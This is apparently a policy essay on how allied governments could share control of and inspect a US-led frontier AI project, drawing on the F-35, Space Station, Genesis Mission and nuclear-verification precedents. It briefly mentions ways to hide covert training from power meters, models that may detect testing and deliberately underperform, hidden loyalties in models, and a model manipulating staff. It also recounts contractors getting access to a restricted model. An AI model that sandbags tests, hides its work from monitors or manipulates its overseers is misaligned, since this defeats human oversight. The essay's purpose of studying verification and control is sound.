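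The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on finding other suppliers for the Turkish parts. Even the higher figure is about an eighth of one per cent of the F-35 programme's acquisition cost. Turkish companies kept supplying some parts for longer than Washington had planned, so the work share gave Turkey a little protection, but not enough to keep it in the programme. In June 2026 GAO still counted seven international partners.

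Washington had a serious reason for the expulsion, and several allies shared its worry about the S-400. But the case also shows that the lead country can threaten to expel a partner, just as a partner can threaten to leave. A partner that relies on the product may have more to fear from expulsion than the lead country has from the partner's departure.

Other buyers began to worry in March 2025, when the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. European politicians asked whether the United States could ground their F-35s. The American programme office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch. There is no good evidence that it has one, but a hostile US government might be able to ground the jets without it. Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason to hesitate over buying the F-35, and Canada's government ordered a review of its plan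 to buy 88.

The concern about spare parts is well founded. The participants share a global pool of parts, which the American programme office manages through its contractors. The pool has been short of parts even without a political dispute. GAO found that the American fleet's "mission capable" rate, the share of time an aircraft can perform at least one of its missions, fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025, partly because of late software and corrosion. A partner that lost access to the pool could probably keep flying for a while by taking parts from some aircraft to repair others.

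A shared AI model would leave some partners even more exposed. If the lead country ran the model in its own data centres and let partners use it over a network, it could cut a partner off within minutes.

### A station in separately owned parts

Each Space Station partner kept the parts it built. A January 1998 agreement governs the station. Its parties are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European governments, which count together as one partner. The Dutch treaty series prints the English text as *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). Under Article 5, each partner keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the modules it registers and over its own nationals on board. No partner owns a percentage of the whole station, so there are no ownership shares on which to base votes.

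Under Article 7 of the Space Station treaty, the management bodies aim for consensus, and the United States, acting through NASA, is responsible for overall management, safety requirements and planning joint operations. A partner may decide alone on a design question that concerns only its own module and that the agreed programme documents don't cover. For deadlocks, the treaty refers to separate memoranda between NASA and the other agencies. Under these, NASA's representative chairs the top board and can decide if the partners don't reach consensus in time, but can't use this power to take away rights that the memoranda guarantee.

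The Space Station partners' strongest rights concern changes to the deal. All the governments must agree in writing to amend the treaty, and the partners must reach consensus before an outside country or company can use a module. Intelsat's minority investors had no such veto over ordinary decisions about their satellites. But the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to hand over technology in breach of national law, so American export controls still apply to what NASA can share.

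The treaty limits the station to "peaceful purposes" but doesn't define the term. Under Article 9, the partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. When the allies were negotiating an earlier version of the agreement in the 1980s, the Pentagon insisted that the United States must be free to do national security research on the station. The clause lets Washington decide what counts as peaceful in American modules. It also lets the Europeans refuse an American experiment in the European laboratory, even though NASA has the right to use part of it. But a partner can't use the clause to deny the others shared resources such as electricity.

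If an AI project copied this rule, Germany could decide which jobs were peaceful enough to run in a data centre on German soil, but it could not cut off power to chips elsewhere because it disapproved of an American job. This would protect Germany from taking part in work it thought wrong. It would do less to stop that work, because a model, unlike a space laboratory, can run in many places at once, and the United States could send the refused job to a data centre in Virginia.

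A partner can leave the station with a year's notice, but Canada faces stricter terms than the others. It supplies the station's robotic arm system, which the treaty calls essential. If Canada leaves, Article 28 requires it to ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, and to provide any drawings, software, spare parts and tools the Americans request. The two countries would negotiate compensation. Any other partner that leaves only has to try to agree terms. Canada might have had a powerful threat in withdrawing its equipment, but the treaty removes most of that threat in advance. An American negotiator would have good reason to ask for a similar clause covering Dutch or Japanese equipment in an AI project.

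### Russia after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the partnership more severely than any dispute among allies would have. The United States and Europe imposed sanctions that affected Russia's space industry. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would prevent the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. Russian spacecraft provided much of the propulsion that kept the station in orbit, while American solar panels supplied part of the Russian segment's electricity.

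In July 2022 Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave after 2024. The same month, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's astronauts, which they began doing that autumn. NASA also rebuked Russia for letting cosmonauts pose on the station with the flags of Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine, but the partnership continued. In 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028. According to *Politics of the International Space Station*, an encyclopaedia article, current commitments run until at least 2028 for Russia and 2030 for the other partners, and NASA plans to bring the station down in 2031 if commercial replacements are ready.

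The European Space Agency suspended cooperation with Russia on a joint Mars rover mission in March 2022 and ended it a few months later, which caused a long delay to the rover. The rover had no crew, and Europe could look for other suppliers. By contrast, cooperation on the station survived the same political break because each side needed the other's equipment every day, and a sudden separation would have endangered people from both countries. Such dependence can keep rivals working together, but it gave neither side much influence over the other's conduct outside the station, and both Russia's war and Western sanctions continued.

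### Belfield's allied project

Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" to train frontier AI. Possible members include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, along with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. It would grow in five phases:

1. Governments agree on the structure, funding, companies and locations of a pilot project, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before the chips exist.
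2. The project builds a computing cluster, trains a frontier model and gives the participants access, with risk assessments and tests throughout.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a bigger cluster and a new model, and make a fresh decision for each later generation, roughly every one to two years.
4. Private and national projects join. The best chips go to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time.
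5. The project makes agreements with rival countries about monitoring, without admitting them as members.

Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria.

| Criteria | Best | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse | Allied | Private | National |
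| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project comes first on five criteria, second on security and last on feasibility. These ranks are Belfield's own judgement, backed by a few paragraphs of argument and presented as a contribution to a debate rather than its resolution. They don't show how far apart the options are. If the allied project is only slightly safer than a national one but much harder to set up, its five first places may matter little.

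A more serious difficulty is who makes the decisions. Belfield expects the allied project to be safer and less prone to misuse partly because it would include "several decision-makers", but also proposes that Washington would most likely decide alone after notifying or consulting its allies. Belfield considers consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by payment, and thinks all of them risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. If the president ordered a misuse of the project, it would therefore go ahead unless the partners could get the president to reconsider.

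Belfield answers that partners would have "voice" and "exit", terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. They would negotiate conditions before joining, raise concerns during the work, and withdraw if they were unhappy enough. The project would have to produce evidence for its partners to discuss, which Belfield thinks would lead to better decisions than a secret chain of command and might also reassure rivals. The argument is plausible for mistakes, because an outsider may spot a flaw in a safety test, but less convincing for deliberate abuse, because officials could leave out of the briefing whatever they expected partners to object to.

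The threat to withdraw would give allies some leverage at the start, because Washington needs their chip factories and equipment. Canada, France and Scandinavia also have cheap or plentiful electricity. Belfield suggests that if Washington excluded its allies, they might build a joint project of their own, or at least slow the American one by withholding what they supply. Belfield also acknowledges that the East Asian allies' reliance on the United States for defence against China weakens this plan.

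Phase 4 would further weaken the threat to leave. By then the partners' own AI developers would have joined the project or moved to smaller models, and the best chips would go to a cluster in the United States. A country that left then would have to rebuild its own industry with older equipment. The best time for partners to bargain is therefore before phase 4, and the repeated funding decisions in phase 3 would give them several opportunities.

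### Japan's part in the Genesis Mission

No allied AI project of this size exists. The nearest case is the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI, which Japan joined in June 2026. President Trump's founding order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission aims to train scientific models on federal data and connect them to supercomputers and robotic laboratories.

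Under the order, American officials set the priorities. The energy secretary runs the Mission, proposes its list of national challenges and reviews the list each year with the president's science adviser. The only reference to other countries is a short clause requiring the adviser to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration. Outside researchers must pass vetting and comply with American rules on classified information and exports.

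Japan's share is modest. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026) says that each country plans to invest $500 million over five years, if its legislature provides the money. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the official who leads the Mission, said the sum reflected the computing, data, facilities and expertise that each side would bring, so it may not all be new cash. The two countries were still discussing how to share important data.

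Eleven joint teams from American national laboratories and Japanese institutes will do the work. *日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (2026), a set of slides from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), lists their subjects, including fusion, biotechnology, particle accelerators, new materials, automated laboratories and AI for mathematics. The ministry also lists the Genesis Mission's 26 original challenges. It groups seven of them under nuclear security and deterrence, and none of those seven is among the joint subjects.

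On shared projects, each country's researchers may use the other's computers, including Japan's supercomputer Fugaku, on the same terms as local researchers. Joint working groups also decide what the individual projects will cover. But the deal is a statement of intent, not a treaty, and neither government's account of it mentions a Japanese vote on the Mission's priorities or a right to object to what the United States does with the rest of the programme.

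In July, soon after Japan joined the Mission, the Pentagon and other agencies joined too, as FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported. The list of challenges grew to 33, and one of the new ones is to speed up the design of weapons components with AI agents. The Pentagon expected to commit more than $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year, which is more than Japan and the Energy Department together plan to spend on their partnership over five years. Japan's own projects can stay civilian, as European modules can on the Space Station, but the programme now has a larger military side than it did when Japan joined.

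The American half of the money is also uncertain. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that Congress has not yet passed the Mission's budget for fiscal 2027, and that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A draft Senate bill would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The Space Station treaty has the same weakness, because each partner's financial obligations depend on its own legislature. Congress can therefore decline to fund even a good agreement that partners have negotiated with an American president.

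### What exit is worth

A partner's threat to leave works if two conditions hold. The partner must lose less by leaving than by accepting the decision it dislikes, or nobody will believe the threat. The lead country must also lose more from the partner's departure than it gains from the decision, or it will let the partner leave.

For example, suppose the United States wants to use a shared model in a way that would benefit it by 20, on some common scale, and harm Japan by 15. If Japan left during the pilot phase, it would lose 10 and the United States would lose 30, because the project still needs Japanese equipment and money. Japan's threat to leave is believable, and the United States should give way. Ten years later, Japan would lose 60 by leaving, because its hospitals, power companies and armed forces all rely on the model. The United States has found other suppliers and would lose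 only 5. Japan's threat now fails both tests, because leaving would hurt Japan more than the 15 it would still suffer by staying, and the United States would lose less from Japan's exit than it would gain from using the model as it wants. The numbers are invented, but Turkey's position in 2019 was close to Japan's later one, and Russia's in 2022 was closer to the earlier one.

A partner can sometimes stop supporting one use of a product without leaving the programme. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel from a warehouse in the Netherlands, because of the risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the laws of war in Gaza. The Netherlands stopped the shipments and remained a partner. Israel could still get parts from elsewhere and kept flying its F-35s.

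Britain, by contrast, continued to send F-35 parts to the global pool when it suspended about thirty licences for arms exports to Israel in September 2024. The government argued that it couldn't keep those parts from Israel without disrupting the whole international fleet, and the High Court rejected a challenge to this policy in June 2025. The pool makes maintenance cheaper for everyone, but because of it, a government with legal concerns about one user thought it had to either supply that user or endanger its own aircraft and those of its allies.

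How partners get access to an AI model would affect how well they could cope with leaving. Belfield describes two options, in which users reach the model over a network or the project transfers the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country. Network access is safer against theft, but a former partner would lose the model immediately. With the weights and its own chips, a former partner could keep running the last version it had received, much as an air force can keep flying jets without new upgrades. The old model would slowly fall behind and might be vulnerable to attacks that newer models can resist, but the partner would have time to find a replacement.

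The founding agreement would have to allow this, because the lead country would probably ask for the weights back. Partners could ask for a year's notice before either side ended access, the same notice that Space Station members must give before withdrawing. They could also ask for the right to run the current model during that year. Keeping some of their public services on a different model would cost more and might work less well, but it would make a later threat to leave more credible.

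## Inspecting secret work

A partner has to know what the project is doing before it can refuse consent, withhold a key or threaten to leave. The facts it needs most, such as what a new model can do and how well the project controls it, are also the ones the lead country most wants to keep from spies. Each foreign inspector who learns them increases the risk of a leak.

Adding inspectors raises the risk of a leak more when few people already have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking, independently of the others. If 30 people can access the model weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3%, and adding 90 inspectors from partner countries raises it to about 11%. If 3,000 people already know a fact, the chance is about 95%, and the same 90 inspectors add about half a percentage point. Spies might try harder to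 recruit inspectors than ordinary staff, which would make the added risk higher in both cases. Still, partners have a much better case for seeing what thousands of employees already know than for getting access to the weights.

### How allies share secrets

Allies require a clearance and a need to know before someone can see a secret, and they also let the country that produced it, called the originator, control where it goes next. A government that receives the secret can't pass it to a third country without the originator's permission. American documents carry markings such as "NOFORN", which bars all foreigners, or "REL TO", followed by a list of the countries allowed to receive them.

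Under originator control, if Washington showed Dutch inspectors a failed safety test, they could not discuss it with Germany unless Washington agreed, even if the Netherlands and Germany needed each other's votes to block the model. To prevent this, the founding agreement would have to clear safety information for all the partners. Parliaments face a similar problem. In 2018 the bodies that review the intelligence services of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland warned of a gap in oversight, because services exchange data across borders while each reviewer can examine only its own country's side.

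The Five Eyes countries share more intelligence than any other group, but their partnership offers little precedent for inspecting secret AI projects. Britain and the United States agreed in 1946 that their exchange of signals intelligence would be "unrestricted" unless both accepted an exception, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later. The members mostly share intelligence about other countries and the means of collecting it. None has a general right to inspect another's secret programmes.

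American law is much stricter about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the sharing of weapons information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Weapon designs are "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates them, and a president can share them only in the ways Congress allows. Since 1954 the law has let allies receive the information they need for joint planning and training. A 1958 amendment let the United States share design information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own atomic weapons. Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, signed an agreement within days.

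Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI. Most other classified information falls under presidential orders, so a president could open an AI project to allied inspectors without new legislation, and the next president could end their access.

### Klaus Fuchs and the contractor

Any proposal for foreign inspectors has to address the risk of espionage, which the case of Klaus Fuchs illustrates. Fuchs was a German-born physicist and communist who became a British subject and went to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in August 1944. The Americans relied on Britain to vet him. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and four years later the Soviet Union tested a close copy. His confession in January 1950 wrecked talks about restoring nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States.

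If a project accepts its partners' security clearances, its security is limited by the weakest vetting among them. Excluding the British would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but it would not have stopped the leaks, because at least two Americans there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were also passing information to the Soviet Union. Fuchs also worked on the design team and knew far more than a treaty inspector would need to know.

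Model weights are harder to steal than a bomb design. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them is easier to spot or prevent, whereas an engineer can memorise the model's architecture. The bigger worry with inspectors is the know-how behind a model, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some of it, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

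AI has had a smaller breach similar to the Fuchs case, though without espionage. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Members of a private online forum gained access to it on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for an outside contractor that did evaluation work. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and that each additional person had made a leak more likely.

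Anthropic's August risk report appears to describe the same episode. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors used a flaw to get an access key, and the route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took the weights. The intruders could no longer use the model once Anthropic cut off their access, so an inspector who can only query a model poses a smaller risk than one who could copy the weights.

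### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, which sets out five security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | A measure that affects inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | Log access to sensitive material |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Restrict and log visits to data centres |
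| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Cut the number of people who can reach the weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Prevent access by third parties |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervise everyone, and isolate the weights from outside networks |

The experts agreed on the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some insisted that the weights could be secure only if no more than a few tens of people had access to them, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through narrow, copy-resistant software, which would also suit inspectors. RAND considered Level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

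That year, Belfield wrote that no company met level 3. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below it, according to assessments described to the Financial Times by two people and summarised in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from earlier in 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, with some level 4 measures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its defences could not stop the most sophisticated insiders and state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required.

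More security would slow the work. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could move to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in isolation soon, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

At security level 3, a capable state can probably steal the weights without recruiting an inspector, so refusing inspectors for fear of theft makes little sense. The objection gets stronger as security improves. A government project that reached level 5 would have closed most other routes to theft, so the people it let in would account for more of the remaining risk. It would also need to treat allied inspectors as vetted insiders, because level 4 already excludes third parties.

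### Where nuclear inspectors stop

Most proposals for inspecting AI borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The comparison is weaker for military AI, because IAEA safeguards mostly exclude military work.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The standard agreement lets them withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty doesn't forbid, such as fuel for a submarine. The country has to tell the IAEA and agree on arrangements with it, but these must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Australia and Brazil have been negotiating such arrangements for submarines. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear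 powers don't have to accept safeguards. They volunteer a list of civilian sites, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect.

The Euratom treaty of 1957, which created Europe's own nuclear inspectorate, goes a little further. Its inspectors check civil material in France, a nuclear power, as they did in Britain before it left Euratom. But Article 84 exempts material that a country is specially processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. In 2005 the European Court of Justice ruled that the treaty did not apply to military activities, in a case about a small research reactor that the Royal Navy had operated in Greenwich.

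An "IAEA for AI" modelled closely on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect companies and leave out national-security projects. But if inspectors accounted for every large civilian data centre, a government would find it harder to hide a military project inside one, and its partners could at least see how many chips had moved out of the inspectors' view.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

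The best precedent for inspecting the secret object itself is a study that Britain and Norway began in 2007 of how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead. The inspectors had to do this without learning the warhead's design, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others build a bomb.

Britain and Norway rehearsed the inspection of warhead dismantlement in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and British experts playing the inspectors, so no real weapon secrets were at risk. The mock warhead held radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors tracked it through mock dismantlement using seals, cameras and radiation measurements, while the hosts controlled where they could go and what they could see. A 2010 exercise in Britain studied this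 "managed access" further, and Sweden and the United States joined a larger simulation at a British air base in 2017.

An information barrier solved the problem of measuring an object without revealing secret information about it. A detector pointed at a sealed container records the gamma rays coming out, whose energies show which radioactive materials are inside. The full reading could also reveal details of the design, so nobody sees it. Instead, it goes to a closed box of simple electronics, which compares it with a standard both sides agreed on beforehand and turns on a green or red light.

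Both sides have to trust the box. The hosts worry that it could secretly store the reading, and the inspectors worry that the hosts have rigged it to show green. Britain and Norway designed theirs together for this reason. The two sides can also build several identical boxes and let the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. But the box used on a real warhead has to stay behind, and the trials did not fully settle how inspectors could trust it. A green light confirms only the agreed property. If the standard is "contains weapons-grade plutonium", a lump of plutonium that was never part of a warhead would pass.

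### What an allied inspector would need

Partners in an AI project would need at least five kinds of information, some of which would reveal very little about how the project builds its models.

| Information | What the project could show | What this might give away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute use | Total chip-hours at each site every month | The size of the effort |
| Start and end of training | Advance notice, and a meter reading to confirm it | The rough length and scale of each run |
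| Rules the model is trained to follow | The full text | Very little about methods |
| Test results | Pass or fail against agreed limits | What the model can do, and perhaps where it is weak |
| Incident reports | What happened, how serious it was and what the project did about it | Security holes, until someone fixes them |

Compute use is probably the easiest part of a secret project to inspect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which data-centre operators count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Belfield suggests sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too slowly may be running undeclared work, but the auditor learns nothing else about that work.

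The rules a model is trained to follow need not be secret. Anthropic publishes the constitution it trains its models on, and has promised to update the published text within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. But an inspector can't tell from the text whether the model follows it or has been trained to have a hidden loyalty. To check, the inspector would want to sample the training data, which would reveal a good deal about the project's methods.

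Partners could start from an existing definition of an incident. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) counts both the theft and the malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents. Partners would have good reason to ask for reports of malicious modification, since someone inside the government could do it without stealing anything. American proposals tend to limit information sharing to domestic bodies. IAPS's *After Mythos*, for example, recommends a federal hub for information about AI risks that would serve American intelligence agencies, the government's AI testing centre and cyber defenders.

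An information barrier might help most with test results. A partner could write its own questions, for example about building a biological weapon, and seal them in a program that both sides had examined. The program would put the questions to the model inside the project's data centre, mark the answers and report only whether the model had stayed below an agreed limit. This would keep the partner from seeing the model and the project from seeing the questions beforehand.

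The inspectors would also have to know that they were testing the right model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. It built this to protect its own systems, but partners could use the same idea to confirm that the model they tested is the one in service. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested and may deliberately underperform. This is a harder problem, and it has no equivalent in nuclear inspections.

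### Reading the power meter

Partners might not believe the project's own compute figures. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders already lack reliable ways to verify what leading companies say about safety and security, and a secret government programme would be harder still to check. Several researchers have therefore looked for measurements that don't depend on the operator's honesty.

Monitoring electricity use is a promising way to detect secret AI training. In a large training run, the chips repeat a cycle of about a second, calculating at full power and then drawing less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows how a meter outside the building could pick up this pattern, using a sonar technique that follows a signal as its rhythm drifts. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs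 from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a meter that judged each one separately would raise about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings allows a much lower rate.

They then tried eight ways of hiding, and only one, wildly varying the amount of work in each step, beat the detector. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, training this way also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held at full scale, a three-month run would take roughly six to eleven months on the same chips.

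These readings all came from a model of a data centre rather than a real one. The detector also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Small-scale work on real equipment has begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electrical current measurements from an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip.

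Detecting a training run is easier than ruling out hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of secret computing that a power record would fail to rule out. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the record ruled out almost nothing. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. With the tightest extra restrictions, including letting inspectors re-run the declared work and compare, the figure fell to 5.9%. At that level, a cluster of 100,000 chips could still hide the work of 5,900.

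Inspectors can learn most by re-running a project's work, but this normally requires the project's code and data. Granting that access is a serious concession because it exposes what the project wants to hide, unless the re-run happens inside a sealed facility that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world as raw evidence for inspectors to check later. It leaves open how inspectors would decide whether the recorded work was allowed.

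Partners in a joint project could use the meter to check whether a paused training run has really stopped, or whether a data centre meant only for running finished models is also training a new one. This is simpler than catching a cheat, because the partners already know that the project trains models. Unlike chip-level approval, the meter can't stop anything, but a government can clamp it onto a cable without waiting for new chips.

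It also can't measure a building that nobody has declared. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose finding hidden chips through supply records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and at first giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They accept that this risks leaking sensitive information. Their plan is for the United States and China, which would expect to spy on each other. Allies who used the same methods on Washington would put much else in the relationship at risk. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the available methods, sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be the hardest ones for a military project.

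### Seven safety features, and which ones partners could join

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a centralised American AGI project contains seven safety features. The plan was written for one country, but several of these features would be natural places for partner countries to add their own rights.

| Feature | Could partners join? |
| --- | --- |
| Reports to the leadership when set triggers occur | Yes, as recipients of a shorter version |
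| Rules for pausing | Yes, with a right to start a short pause |
| A board with binding authority | Perhaps, by nominating members |
| Internal audit and a separate team that estimates risk | Yes, with a few cleared specialists |
| A division for intelligence and crisis planning | Mostly no |
| A project to develop verification technology | Yes, and the plan invites it |
| A plan for using AI to do AI research | Only to see the limits |

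The project would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. It would also report whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list of dangers, and whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. At the time of the plan, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project grew 64-fold, those rules would trigger six, three and two reports. Partners would do well to ask for the doubling rule. When giving notice of a trigger, the project would not need to explain how it achieved the increase.

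Urgent warnings would follow the model of CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Adding allied capitals to the list of recipients would be technically simple. Staff could dispute a safety decision through a representative who kept their names secret. If a partner's specialists worked on the project, they would need the same protection from both their own government and the American one.

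Under the pause rules, even a junior technician could have a training run stopped by calling a designated officer. The project would keep this officer away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need a written justification within the hour and more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. An allied inspector on site could have the same right as the technician with little disruption, since a mistaken or malicious pause would soon lapse.

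Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks, which would rule out remote shutdown, including by kill switches held abroad. Even the president would have to act through the officer on site, and a partner that wanted its own switch would need its own person in the building.

The most important body would be a board of civilian experts on AI risk, which would vote at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training, after it, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that continuing is acceptably safe. The project would stop unless a supermajority voted to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far beyond today's, and concludes that pauses are likely.

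This arrangement favours a worried minority. If the board had five members and needed four votes to approve a model, two experts whom the partners trusted could hold it back. Getting such experts appointed would be difficult, because the plan draws on American nuclear safety boards, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Congress is also unlikely to give foreign officials binding power over a defence programme. But the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates for one of the nuclear safety boards, and partners could be allowed to add names to a similar list. The board might then include Americans whose judgement the partners respected, though those members would have no obligation to them.

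Even a board full of allied nominees would leave a large gap in oversight, because Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic uses to the government. The board could refuse to let an unreliable model help plan a cyberattack, but it would have no say over whether the government launched one with a reliable model.

Partners could join the auditors and the risk team more easily, because both are already separate from the people building the model. The risk team would estimate the probability of disaster at every checkpoint, and partners could see the estimate without learning the methods behind the model. Joining the crisis planners would be harder. They would prepare for stolen weights, threats of war and an attempted coup inside the project, and Washington would be unlikely to discuss all of this with governments that might be involved.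 Partners could see the limits that the plan for automated research would set on how far AI may speed up the work, but the plan's detailed research agendas would reveal methods.

The verification project is the best place to begin. Hastings-Woodhouse would put it in a national laboratory outside the core programme, with less strict security clearances, and suggests working with similar efforts abroad. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, then enemies, jointly measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 to find out whether they could use their instruments to verify compliance with a treaty. Allies could build and test meters and information barriers now, before anyone has agreed to be inspected.

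### What the AI institutes have done so far

Governments have some experience testing models built by others. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and other abilities before their release. Institutes from several more countries have since run joint exercises, mainly to compare their methods. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the British institute confirmed the rapid progress in cyber skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026. A foreign government body has therefore already examined some of the most sensitive American models.

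Classified testing has more often been done within a single country. In 2024 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons began testing one of Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether it could reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency could ask questions that no company may lawfully write down, and Anthropic could learn whether its model had a problem without receiving the secrets. This is similar to an information barrier, except that people rather than a device keep the secrets from being passed on.

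In all these cases, a company chose to give the testers access. Anthropic now plans to place independent evaluators inside the company and give them deeper access, and has promised a proposal by mid-December 2026 on how governments could support this. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, covers assessing a model's security as well as its abilities, and partners would want both assessed.

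No government has publicly let another country's institute test a defence model that the government itself built and owns. The British institute would be the obvious first candidate, given its experience with American models and Britain's membership in the Five Eyes. A sealed test with a yes-or-no result would require the United States to disclose less to Britain than it already does by sharing nuclear secrets.

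## Would shared oversight prevent abuse of power?

Inspectors can tell partners whether a project is following its rules. That is less help if the government running the project wants to use it against domestic opponents or weaker countries, and is strong enough to change the rules. The main argument for multinational control is that sharing a project makes this kind of abuse much less likely. It depends on four claims:

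1. Whoever commands very capable AI could do without the soldiers and officials whose refusal now limits rulers.
2. A single government is more likely to misuse such AI than several governments together.
3. Partners will demand checks because they fear for themselves.
4. Those checks will hold when someone tries to break them.

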